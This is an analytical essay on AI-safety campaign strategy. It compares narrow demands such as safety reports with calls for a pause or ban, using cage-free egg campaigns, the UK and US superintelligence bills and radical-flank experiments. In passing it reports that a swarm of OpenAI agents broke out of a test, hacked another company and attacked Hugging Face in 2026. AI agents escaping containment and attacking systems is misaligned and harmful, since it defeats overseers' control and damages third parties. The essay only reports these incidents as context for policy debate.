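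Because the pledges included the word "worldwide", campaigners could show exactly how the companies retreated. Unilever has said it will end its global commitment. Kraft Heinz's September 2026 policy covers North America and Europe, and elsewhere the company says it will "continue to monitor" whether cage-free eggs are available and affordable. Sodexo, a catering firm, has extended its deadline to as late as 2035 in some countries. The wording didn't prevent these retreats, but without it the companies could have claimed success based on their Western figures.

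Companies did keep most of the earlier pledges. Sarfas (2025), in *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*, reported that companies had fulfilled 92% of the commitments due by the end of 2024, up from 89% a year before. That count covers 1,147 companies, according to Ethical Marketing News' *New Report*. It leaves out 2025, the biggest year, when more than 1,000 further commitments fell due, including those of over 100 global companies. In January 2026, the Open Wing Alliance named nine restaurant companies, among them Shake Shack and Krispy Kreme, that had not reported meeting their commitments.

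American food manufacturers also have a mixed record on their cage-free pledges. The Humane League's *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (2026) lists Hershey, Danone and Campbell's as having fulfilled their pledges, and Land O'Lakes, Flowers Foods and HP Hood as having removed theirs. Alinsky had seen a similar failure in Chicago, where the authorities stopped honouring promises to the Woodlawn neighbourhood once the political threat behind them had gone. He concluded that organisers must keep up the pressure until the target delivers.

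The 92% figure also counts companies, not hens. A commenter on *As of July 2025, 92% of cage-free egg commitments*, a forum post about the result, suggested weighting companies by the number of eggs they handle. This could change the rate a lot. If nine companies that use a million eggs each keep their promises and one that uses 91 million doesn't, the rate is 90% by company and 9% by egg.

It is also uncertain how much of the change the campaigns caused. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* cautions that tracking data can't prove that outreach produced the pledges, because new laws may have prompted some of them. In recent years, ten US states have banned battery cages for laying hens or restricted sales of eggs from caged hens. Nearly half of the US flock is now cage-free, and campaigns, laws and ordinary demand presumably all contributed. Still, a company that publishes a pledge to a campaign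 group, with the group's wording and a date, was probably responding at least partly to that group.

### From eggs to AI companies

In August 2023 Jamie Harris, who had worked in animal advocacy, argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that people worried about AI should learn from these corporate campaigns. In theory, the method is easy to apply to AI companies. A group finds out what a company could reasonably do, brings it a specific request, negotiates, and goes public if the company refuses. The Midas Project's 2024 campaign against Cognition was an early attempt at something similar.

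There is good reason to doubt the comparison with cage-free egg campaigns. A restaurant chain that gives up caged eggs can buy another kind that farmers already produce, but an AI company can't switch to a superintelligence known to be safe, because nobody sells one. This is less of a problem for disclosure demands, since every developer knows how to publish a report, but a report doesn't by itself make the product safer.

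Partial success also achieves less in AI campaigns than in egg campaigns. When one food company changes its orders, the hens that would have supplied it are better off whatever its competitors do. But if one AI developer becomes careful and another builds an uncontrollable system, the careful developer's customers are in as much danger as everyone else. Egg campaigners could also begin with the weaker of several thousand food companies and use each agreement to press the next, whereas there are only a handful of frontier AI developers.

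The timetable may be the biggest difference. Cage-free pledges were easy to make partly because companies had so long to carry them out. Many people who fear advanced AI don't think there is a decade to spare, so they would have to ask for something a company can do within months. This rules out most changes that are expensive and pushes such a campaign back towards asking for transparency.

### Scoring three demands

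Some organisers use a scoring grid to choose between demands. M+R Strategic Services' *Choosing a Policy Advocacy Goal* has groups rate each option from 1 to 3 on questions such as whether it has a clear decision-maker and whether it is politically winnable. The table below applies the same scale to three AI policy demands. The scores are illustrative, and readers can substitute their own. A 3 always favours choosing the demand, so a 3 for cost means the demand costs the target little.

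| Demand and target | Power to grant | Checkability | Cost to target | Breadth of support | Effect on the danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety report on release day (one company) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 13 |
| Liability law (a legislature) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Pause in frontier development (one company) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 9 |

The report scores well because a company can publish it alone, anyone can see whether it's out, and people with very different views of AI can agree that it should exist. A legislature has full power to pass a liability law, but its members would face a fight with a rich industry and might pass something so full of exemptions that both sides claimed victory. A company can pause its own work but not its rivals', and outsiders would notice a missing product launch much more easily than a secret training run. The score of 2 for a pause's breadth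 of support is a compromise, because Transformer quotes Felix de Simone of PauseAI US as saying that a pause is "broadly popular with the US public", but few officials have endorsed one.

The ranking depends heavily on giving every column the same weight. Suppose that effect on the danger counts *w* times as much as each of the others. The report then scores 12 + *w*, the liability law 8 + 2*w*, and the pause 6 + 3*w*. The report and the pause tie at *w* = 3, and above that the pause wins. The liability law never comes first. Someone who thinks advanced AI will probably kill everyone would presumably choose a high *w*, and could accept every score in the table and still demand a pause.

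A three-point scale also hides very large differences between demands. If a campaign had a 30% chance of winning the report and a 1% chance of winning the pause, the pause would be the better bet whenever it reduced the danger more than thirty times as much as the report. Defenders of narrow demands can answer that winning the report improves the odds of later wins, whereas a failed campaign for a pause may bring no lasting benefit. The grid omits these later effects because it rates each demand as if the group would make no others.

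### Precise policy without a mass movement

Anton Leicht also wants precise AI policy, but thinks a popular movement is the wrong way to get it. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), he argued that useful proposals have to change as the technology does. Experts can drop an outdated proposal quickly, but members of a movement may see a change of demand as a betrayal. PauseAI's 2024 proposal contains both a pause at GPT-4's level and a threshold of 10^25 operations. Leicht pointed out that a movement built around either one would, by the time he wrote, have been demanding something unworkable.

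He also wrote that small demands, such as transparency rules and whistleblower protections, "don't have the scale or sound to rally and motivate a movement". Road safety campaigners can see deaths fall and move on from seatbelts to speed limits, but nobody can see the risk of extinction fall. Leicht therefore expected an AI movement to drift towards more popular complaints about jobs, the environment or big technology companies, and he expected politicians to satisfy it with laws that did little about the original danger.

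Such a movement could also damage the support that already exists. In 2025, 99 senators voted to reject a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. Leicht thought they did so because they believed the public opposition was genuine, and that they might have dismissed it if safety groups had visibly organised it. He prefers narrow groups that speak for a real constituency, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on legislation against child sexual abuse material. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, told Transformer he worried that passionate people with a poor understanding of the subject would overwhelm any alliance with the wider anti-AI groups. He gave the dispute over data centres' water use as an example.

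Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, replied in the same article that many technical and policy people underestimate the public's ability to understand complicated subjects. She thought climate groups had succeeded by pursuing many demands, some of them very specific, under one agreed aim, but she wasn't sure that AI groups could agree on an aim. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, a forum post, also argues for talking to people as equals in unions, churches and town halls.

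Leicht's point about outdated demands applies most strongly to technical thresholds. A demand that companies publish their safety tests on release day doesn't become outdated when the models improve. His doubt that narrow demands motivate people is harder to answer, and PauseAI's campaign against Google DeepMind is mixed evidence. Volunteers protested and wrote to their representatives about the details of safety reporting, which is rather surprising if Leicht is right. But the protest was small, and the local newspaper's report left out the narrow demands.

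## The case for demanding a pause or a ban outright

PauseAI, ControlAI and MIRI all want governments to stop companies from building superintelligence, and they usually ask for exactly that. They gained some well-known allies in October 2025, when an open letter called for a prohibition on developing it. The signatories included Steve Bannon; Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser; and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Lord Hunt explains in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that the prohibition could be lifted only if scientists agreed that the work can be safe and controllable and the public strongly supported it.

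Campaigners make four main arguments for demanding a pause or a ban: small measures leave the danger in place, candour earns trust, opponents fight mild bills as hard as strong ones, and there may be no time for a series of small steps.

### What a small measure leaves in place

A company can publish every safety report on time and still build a superintelligence. Campaigners make the same objection to much larger measures, such as slowing AI development. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) urged AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Miotti replied for ControlAI, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, that slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction. If nobody can control a superintelligence, building it in 2032 instead of 2028 would not make it less deadly.

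This is too strong, because researchers could use the extra time to work out how to control such a system. The value of a delay depends on how likely they are to succeed. Suppose they have a 10% chance each year of solving the problem, superintelligence is two years away, and it kills everyone if the problem is still unsolved. The risk is then 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. A slowdown that adds two years cuts it to about 66%. A worldwide ban that held until researchers succeeded would cut it to zero, so a campaign for that ban would need a 19% chance of winning to reduce the risk as much as a guaranteed two-year slowdown. If the yearly chance of a solution is only 1%, the campaign would need about a 2% chance of winning.

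Someone very pessimistic about the research can therefore sensibly demand a ban even if they expect to lose. The calculation leaves out any harm a failed campaign might do and the benefits people would forgo without superintelligence, which Amodei thinks are large.

A ban in one country has the same weakness as a small measure, because somebody can build the system elsewhere. Miotti accepts this and wants any American ban to come with international agreements. PauseAI wants an international agency to decide when developers may build more powerful systems. It thinks governments could enforce a pause because the supply chain for AI chips is centralised. That centralisation would help governments block new data centres, but it would do less to control the chips companies already own or to stop developers who learn to train dangerous models with fewer chips. PauseAI UK leaves the details of enforcement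 largely to groups such as MIRI.

It is also unclear why rival governments would sign a treaty. Hunt argues that an arms race endangers even the leading military powers, since they could lose control of military systems that use AI. He adds that states have agreed on contentious issues before. But a government would still be tempted to cheat if it believed its own superintelligence would obey it. A treaty would need inspections and fairly wide agreement among governments that the danger is real.

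### Candour, and a demand in the name

If a campaigner warns a lawmaker about human extinction and then asks for a better model card, the lawmaker may wonder how serious the warning was. Advocates of broad demands would rather say what they fear and ask for what they think would prevent it.

Some politicians seem to want plainer speech. After Amodei's September essay, Representative Ro Khanna complained that AI executives behave like priests who speak Latin to keep everyone else in the dark. According to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026), he asked Amodei to state his own probability of doom and called for a ban on AI that improves itself. People inside the companies have also been blunt. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, who supports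 a ban and thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path. Such statements make a ban harder to dismiss as the idea of people who don't understand the technology, though they don't show that candour persuades people who weren't already worried.

PauseAI UK also sees an advantage in having its main demand in its name, because this makes the demand hard for the group to drop and hard for outsiders to misrepresent. Campaigners often have strong short-term reasons to water down their demands, such as getting a meeting with a minister. The group believes that doing so would reduce its long-term impact by drawing attention away from the most severe risks.

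Despite its name, PauseAI UK also campaigns for measures short of a pause. It has launched a campaign for a British AI liability bill, which it considers the most useful law the UK could realistically pass in the short term. It has also worked on amendments to a cybersecurity bill, including one that would set up a way to report to AISI cyberattacks that use AI in novel ways. The name therefore commits the group to an ultimate goal but leaves it free to choose its next demand. It also makes it awkward for the group to change its mind if a pause turns out to be the wrong remedy.

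PauseAI UK is more candid with some audiences than others about what worries it most. It expects many people to care more about losing their jobs or about autonomous weapons than about extinction, and it treats those worries as both important in themselves and a stepping stone.

Such a frank demand could drive away allies who have other complaints about AI. Common Dreams quotes the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein as saying that there is no risk of superintelligence arriving and that the real threat is "the technofascists" who control the software. She could support a liability law, but she has no obvious reason to support a ban on something she doesn't expect to exist. But Pull The Plug, which focuses on AI's existing harms, organised a march in London with PauseAI UK in February 2026. About 300 people came, with equal numbers from each group.

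### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI presents its broad demand to lawmakers individually and ends each briefing by asking for their public support. Its counts of 279 lawmakers briefed and 120 supporters come from different dates, so their ratio isn't a reliable success rate. Lawmakers who agree to a meeting about extinction are also likely to be more open to the idea than their colleagues.

Miotti mostly credits events with moving lawmakers. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that people building superintelligence believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Miotti writes that this woke up lawmakers around the world, after a summer when a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and hacked into another company. He relies heavily on warnings from people with no obvious motive to exaggerate, such as Nobel laureates, and from company chiefs who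 might be expected to play down the danger.

Miotti also tries to make the ban look smaller. He says he wants to stop only autonomous systems that no human can control, and he calls AI in general vital for defence, science and economic competitiveness. This lets a lawmaker support a ban on superintelligence without opposing the whole technology industry. It also means someone has to define where ordinary AI ends, which is difficult.

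Even if events persuaded lawmakers more than the briefings did, the briefings may still have mattered by giving worried lawmakers something to support. ControlAI drafted the British ban bill and has shared a draft with congressional offices of both parties. The British bill reached Parliament at about the time of Coxon's resignation, so ControlAI probably started work on it before then.

### When opponents fight mild bills too

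Moderate demands make sense if they reduce opposition. Some advocates stopped believing that they do after large AI companies fought SB 1047, a fairly mild California safety bill, and the governor vetoed it. They argue that if a campaign will face a hard fight either way, it may as well demand something that would remove the danger.

Governments have since given them more reason to think so. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that the British government rejected a "kill switch", a means of turning off an AI model in an emergency. The government also rejected a ban, which is a much bigger request. In the United States, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Republicans in Congress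 have struggled to agree even on AI rules far less sweeping than a ban.

Advocates can also point to Anthropic, which speaks more favourably about regulation than most of its competitors. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a policy organisation, says the company has put its influence behind only one federal bill. Common Dreams describes that bill as an industry draft from October 2026 that would have overridden (preempted) certain state AI laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models to cases of imminent catastrophic harm.

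This evidence shows that mild proposals meet resistance, but not that they meet as much as strong ones. A company that spends heavily against a reporting rule might spend ten times as much to stay in business. Companies also accept some narrow measures. Anthropic and then OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. The newsletter writer Zvi says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that they haven't delivered the full access they promised, but neither company has agreed to anything like a ban. How hard opponents fight also matters less than whether they win, and SB 1047 needed only the governor's signature to become law.

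### Too little time for small steps

A step-by-step campaign might win safety reports one year, outside audits a few years later, and legal limits after that. Many who demand a pause don't expect to have that long. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and Nobel laureate, has warned that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act, and Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona said in response to similar warnings that action can't wait until 2027.

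But broad demands also take a long time to meet. A treaty has to be negotiated and a new agency has to hire inspectors, whereas a company can publish a test report tomorrow. PauseAI UK says that attendance at its protests has doubled roughly every seven months, and it imagines a march of a million people forcing the prime minister to open negotiations. Starting from the 300 who marched in February 2026, attendance would reach a million around the end of 2032 at that rate.

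PauseAI UK doesn't expect growth to stay so smooth. In its scenario, an AI catastrophe that falls short of extinction alarms millions of people, and the group immediately calls them onto the streets. It plans to use such an event to get a global pause mentioned in every major newspaper. This is a better answer to the shortage of time than the growth figures, because people in a crisis tend to turn to proposals that already exist. The incidents of summer 2026 had a somewhat similar effect. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July, and lawmakers in two countries had introduced bans by the end of September, though introducing a bill is easier than passing one.

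### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026. It would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying or operating artificial superintelligence, and require the UK to promote an international ban.

The bill defines superintelligence by the damage it could do. The definition, quoted in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), covers an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. This avoids an argument about what intelligence is, but an inspector couldn't safely wait to see whether a finished system had that ability. Much therefore depends on the bill's controls on "precursors", meaning resources or inputs that developers could use to build a superintelligence. These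 controls would hardly affect most companies if regulators applied them only to the very largest training projects, but applying them to today's frontier models would bring the ban close to a pause.

More than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham, the prime minister, to back the bill, but the government said it wasn't the right approach, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. That is only about one in twenty members of the two houses. But it is more than the 63 politicians, some of them from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, who had signed PauseAI's letter to Google DeepMind a year earlier asking for better safety reporting. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a different group did the lobbying and the incidents of summer 2026 had happened in between, but it counts against the assumption that a broad demand must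 drive respectable supporters away.

Sobel's bill is a private member's bill, meaning an individual MP introduced it without the government's backing. Such bills rarely become law. Parliament scheduled the second reading, the first debate on the bill's general principles, for 13 November, and Mondaq's commentators thought the bill was unlikely to get much further.

### The Sanders and Casar bill

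On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a plan to ban superintelligent AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. He introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate on 23 September, and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced it in the House the next day.

The definition of superintelligence appears to have changed between Sanders and Casar's one-page summary and the House bill. The summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that can match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The bill's definition, as The Standard describes it, covers systems that surpass human abilities across most fields. Both versions also cover a system capable of disempowering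 humanity. The difference between matching and surpassing matters. On the day Sanders announced the plan, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which the company's president said could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. Under the summary's wording, a prosecutor could have argued that the permanent ban already applied to it.

The bill also contains a pause on advanced AI systems, generally those whose developers used at least 10^25 operations to train them, the same figure that PauseAI proposed in 2024. Companies couldn't train, modify or fine-tune (further train) such systems, or deploy any they hadn't yet released. Read literally, this would stop a company from retraining a model to fix a safety flaw. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued the required safety rules. After that, companies would need the department's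 approval to deploy advanced systems.

People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, companies could lose their authorisation to operate, and the department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet.

The head of the department would adjust the computing threshold every year. This partly answers Leicht's complaint that a movement ends up defending outdated numbers, because the law could change without a new campaign. But the bill's effect would also depend on who runs the department. A president who opposed the pause could appoint someone to write weak rules quickly and raise the threshold.

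By early November both versions were still in committee. They will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Their prospects should improve somewhat then, because Democrats won the House and Senate in the midterms. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the margins as at least 259 to 173 and 56 to 44, and cites an exit poll in which over half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Ansari, one of the bill's original supporters, wants the new majority to make a pause and a ban its top priorities.

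The majority is still too small to override a veto, which takes two thirds of each house, and many Democrats may not want a ban. Lau and colleagues write that the form of Congress's work on AI is unclear.

### Amodei's outline for slowing without stopping

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes five principles for AI legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of advanced models before training them or using them internally. Independent testers would examine the models, and the government could block any it judged unsafe. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a more capable one, and it would have to meet safety thresholds before going further.

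Amodei wants states to remain free in most areas to pass stricter laws, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from liability. He also said Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model does what its developers intend). The outline goes well beyond a demand for disclosure, since the government could keep a model off the market, but it would let development continue.

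Casar answered the same night that Congress must ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". Other critics doubted that the measures would achieve even their own aims. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, thought the waiting periods were too short and said that nothing in the outline would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, which studies where AI is heading, argued that no one knows how to reliably predict the dangers a model will pose later. Regulators who approve models one at a time could therefore end up giving a dangerous company official approval.

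This last criticism is the most damaging for the outline, because the outline's tests and thresholds depend on measuring danger correctly. A pause would avoid this problem while the pause lasted. But regulators couldn't sensibly end the pause until someone had solved it, so anyone who accepts the criticism should expect a very long pause.

Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" because, he says, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

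Zvi points out that the first reason seems to apply to a pause by the United States alone, while most campaigners want an international one. He also thinks the American lead over China is large enough to make the worry manageable. The objection is stronger against the Sanders and Casar bill, which would halt American development at once but could only instruct the government to seek agreements abroad.

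The second reason against a pause, and the harder one to dismiss, is that it could delay cures. In his September essay, Amodei predicted that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentioned that his father had died of an illness that became curable a few years later. If he is right, each year of delay means more deaths. Miotti can reply that he would ban only superintelligence and leave medical AI alone. Sanders and Casar can't fully make that reply, because their pause would halt work on every model above the threshold, including any that would have helped find cures.

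On the third reason, Zvi complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks developers can build such systems safely, or how he would find out in time that they can't. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country and company joined it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support a pause on roughly those terms, according to Sen. Bernie Sanders' office (*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). In February Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did the same, which doesn't settle whether he would ever agree to stop.

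## The case for combining narrow and broad demands

Hassabis and Amodei have both said they might slow down if their rivals did. Stop the AI Race wants them and the other chief executives to promise that they would. The demand is very large, but because it is conditional, one company can agree to it without waiting for anyone else. A single group can also combine narrow and broad demands by being open about a large goal while pressing a small demand. Or several groups can divide the work, with some demanding a ban while others negotiate over reports and audits.

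### A pause with a condition

In its invitation to a march on 21 March 2026, Stop The AI Race (2026) asked each laboratory's chief executive to promise publicly to halt frontier work if all rival laboratories "credibly" did the same, with independent auditors checking compliance. Supporters marched to the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to put this demand to Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk. The group had first put it to Hassabis in September 2025.

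The condition is meant to answer the usual excuse, which Amodei gave when he said he couldn't slow down because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by racing whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone stopped. Stop the AI Race doesn't ask any company to stop alone, so a company that makes the promise can carry on as before if its rivals refuse. An executive who still won't promise can't blame the competition and has to defend building these systems even if everyone else would stop. Amodei did roughly that in November, when he called a pause undesirable as well as infeasible, and the condition addresses only the claim that a pause is infeasible.

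But the wording leaves a gap. Suppose Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were the only laboratories, and all three had promised to pause if the other two paused. If all three kept training, nobody would have broken a promise. If Anthropic then stopped, OpenAI could keep training because Google DeepMind had not stopped. The third company would have to stop only after the other two had, so somebody would need to go first or set a date for everyone. The problem disappears if doing the same means making the same promise, because the pause would then start when the last company signed. Trazzi seems to treat agreement and enforcement as separate steps. Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, quotes him as saying that once everyone agrees on the conditional pause, "I think we can enforce" it.

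Verification is a bigger difficulty. In a prisoner's dilemma a company gains most by training in secret while its rivals pause, so much depends on what "credibly" means. The invitation mentions independent auditors but doesn't specify who would appoint them, whether they could enter Chinese data centres, how large a training run would count, what would happen if they found one, or when the pause would end. A cynical executive could therefore make the promise expecting never to have to keep it, because nobody could show that the condition had been met. MIRI's draft treaty deals with many of these questions, but it is much longer than a one-sentence promise.

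Before the group's next march, on 11 July, the organisers gave more detail about their demands. According to Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*, they now wanted an international agreement that included China. People could keep using existing AI systems, while companies would stop training larger, more capable ones and move their researchers to narrower applications and safety. These details don't explain how anyone would check that companies had stopped.

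The companies' position moved closer to the group's after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that month. Fortune (2026) reported that the labs wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. This offer is also conditional, but it requires the government to act first. The labs were responding to the incident, and there is no sign that the marches influenced them much.

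None of the chief executives appears to have made the promise itself. In January, four months after Stop the AI Race protested outside his offices, Hassabis said at Davos that he would be open to a conditional pause and named international coordination as a key bottleneck. The group cited his statement as evidence that "public pressure works." The protest may have made an interviewer more likely to raise the subject, but Hassabis might have given the same answer without it, and being open to a pause doesn't commit him to anything.

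Conditions also tend to get lost before demands reach the public. Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026) reported that the nearly 200 marchers wanted companies to halt progress "unless all leading labs agree to pause simultaneously". Read literally, this demand would have each company stop until its rivals agreed to stop, and then presumably resume.

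### A large goal with a small demand

Three weeks before the San Francisco march, PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug marched in London past the offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta. They demanded that the chief executives of leading AI companies publicly support a pause, which PauseAI (2026) described as the first step towards binding international regulation.

This demand was smaller than Stop the AI Race's because it called for an opinion without a promise to act on it. PauseAI counted Hassabis's remarks as support in principle and wanted the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to follow him. A company could meet the demand in an interview and continue training its models. Such a statement would still help campaigners, because an executive who had publicly backed a pause would find it more awkward to lobby against one. No company seems to have responded publicly to the march.

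PauseAI used the same combination in 2025, when it restated its goal of a moratorium alongside its three demands to Google DeepMind. An obvious risk is that a target will stop believing the small demand is the real one. Organisers expect a company to give in when refusing becomes harder than agreeing. But if the company expects the same people back next month with a bigger demand, agreeing won't relieve the pressure much, and it may resist from the start.

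Campaigners can reply that hiding the larger goal would be worse. Any company can look up what PauseAI wants, and a group caught concealing its aims would lose trust on everything else. A group can also state in advance what it will do if the company agrees, such as confirming publicly that the company kept its word and ending the protests on that issue. Food companies surely know that The Humane League's larger goal goes far beyond cages, and they have still made cage-free pledges to it and its allies. Likewise, the burden on Google of naming a model's outside testers is about the same whoever asks.

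This reply is weaker when the small demand would help campaigners win the large one. A grocer that stops buying eggs from caged hens doesn't produce evidence for closing egg farms, but an AI developer that publishes alarming test results does produce evidence for a pause. Many of the people demanding the results hope to use them this way. A company that suspects this has a real reason to refuse, even if the campaigners promise to end their protests.

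### Dividing the work between groups

A group with no larger goal wouldn't arouse this suspicion. It could negotiate over safety reports while PauseAI or ControlAI demanded a pause or a ban. Each might also help or hurt the other through the radical flank effect, in which a movement's more extreme groups raise or lower support for its moderate ones. The extreme group may make the moderate one look reasonable by contrast, or make the whole movement look unreasonable.

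The effect could also work through bargaining. A food company may be more willing to accept a charity's welfare demand if refusing could mean dealing later with activists who break into farms, take animals and film the conditions. Similarly, an AI company that fears a ban would accept outside audits if it thought they would make the ban less likely.

Historical cases alone rarely show whether a radical flank helped. A group may turn to extreme tactics because its moderate rivals are already winning, which would make the group appear to have caused their success. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) therefore ran two online experiments, reported in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*. They varied the extreme group's tactics separately from its aims, and only the aims correspond to a campaign's demands.

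The first experiment had 1,116 participants, with equal numbers of Republicans, Democrats and independents. Each read about an animal rights group with either moderate aims (better farm conditions and less meat-eating) or extreme ones (an end to all human consumption of animals). The group either held peaceful marches and teach-ins, or blocked traffic, doused streets and delivery trucks in blood and entrails, and sometimes advocated violence. Everyone then read the same description of a second group, which held peaceful demonstrations against cruelty on farms, and rated their support for that second group.

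The second experiment repeated the design with 1,656 people and two climate groups. The first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. Its members either marched peacefully or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at their employees' cars. The table gives average support for the second, moderate group in each condition.

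| What the first group was like | Animal rights (7-point scale) | Climate (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate tactics, moderate aims | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Moderate tactics, extreme aims | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Extreme tactics, moderate aims | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Extreme tactics, extreme aims | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Extreme tactics raised average support for the moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25 in the first experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2 in the second. Both gains are small, about a seventh of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). Extreme aims made no statistically significant difference to support in either experiment. In the first, people identified somewhat more with the moderate group after reading about extreme aims, but this didn't happen in the second.

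After reading about stone-throwing, people saw the peaceful group as less radical, identified with it more and so supported it more. Simpson and colleagues think the contrast between the groups' tactics caused this. They suspect that aims matter less than tactics because the public pays more attention to what activists do than to what they say they want.

The extreme aims did reduce support for the group that held them. In the animal rights experiment, average support for the first group was 4.46 with moderate aims and 2.53 with extreme ones. A pause would probably repel people less than an end to meat, since PauseAI US believes most Americans like the idea of a pause. But these results give little reason to expect that demanding a ban will make safety reports more popular. PauseAI doesn't allow its members to do anything illegal, and most AI groups use similar tactics: marching, lobbying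 and writing letters. They differ mainly in what they demand, so they belong in the first two rows of the table.

The experiments provide less evidence about the bargaining version of the effect. Participants rated two fictional groups within minutes of each other, which makes a contrast more likely, and none of them was a minister or an executive choosing between two real proposals. Outside an experiment, opponents can also tell the public that the moderates and the radicals are the same people, which Simpson and colleagues expect to weaken the benefit or even reverse it. Opponents could easily say this about PauseAI, which makes both kinds of demand.

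Later studies of tactics also have conflicting results. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* describes a preregistered experiment in which a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens read about protests ranging from a peaceful march to infrastructure damage. The extreme protests didn't raise support for a more moderate group, and they lowered support for climate policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports two smaller experiments. A radical flank raised support for the moderates in a British dispute over university catering, but in an American campaign against fracking it only lowered support for the radicals.

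Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports milder harm in other studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 people in the UK. Disruptive protests put participants off the activists but didn't reduce their support for the wider climate movement. The French experiment deserves the most weight because of its size, and it suggests that moderate groups shouldn't count on any help from a radical flank.

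### Insulate Britain

Defenders of radical flanks often cite Insulate Britain, a group that blocked major roads in 2021. According to The Independent's *Remember Insulate Britain?*, it demanded that the government insulate all social housing by 2025 and set out a plan to insulate every British home by 2030. The group combined disruptive tactics with fairly ordinary aims. In February 2022 it announced that it had failed, according to The Earthbound Report's *What can we learn from Insulate Britain?* (2022).

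Social Change Lab, where Cathy Rogers works, is more positive. According to Transformer, it credits the protests with massively raising the profile of home insulation. Transformer adds that more moderate groups then gained traction and won policy changes. Two academics, Berglund and Hayes, had already argued in *Insulate Britain* that drivers annoyed by a roadblock were unlikely to turn against insulation, so the group could "take the hit" and still get the subject into the news.

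The Climate Emergency Fund also claims a success, though it pays for disruptive climate protest and so has an interest in showing that it works. Its page *Great Britain dedicates 1 billion pounds to home insulation* cites the Labour Party's decision to make insulation part of its core platform in April 2022 and the £1 billion scheme the government announced that November. But energy bills were rising steeply at the time, which gave Labour and the government a strong reason to act even without protest. The scheme was also far smaller than the demand, at about £34 for each of Britain's 29 million homes.

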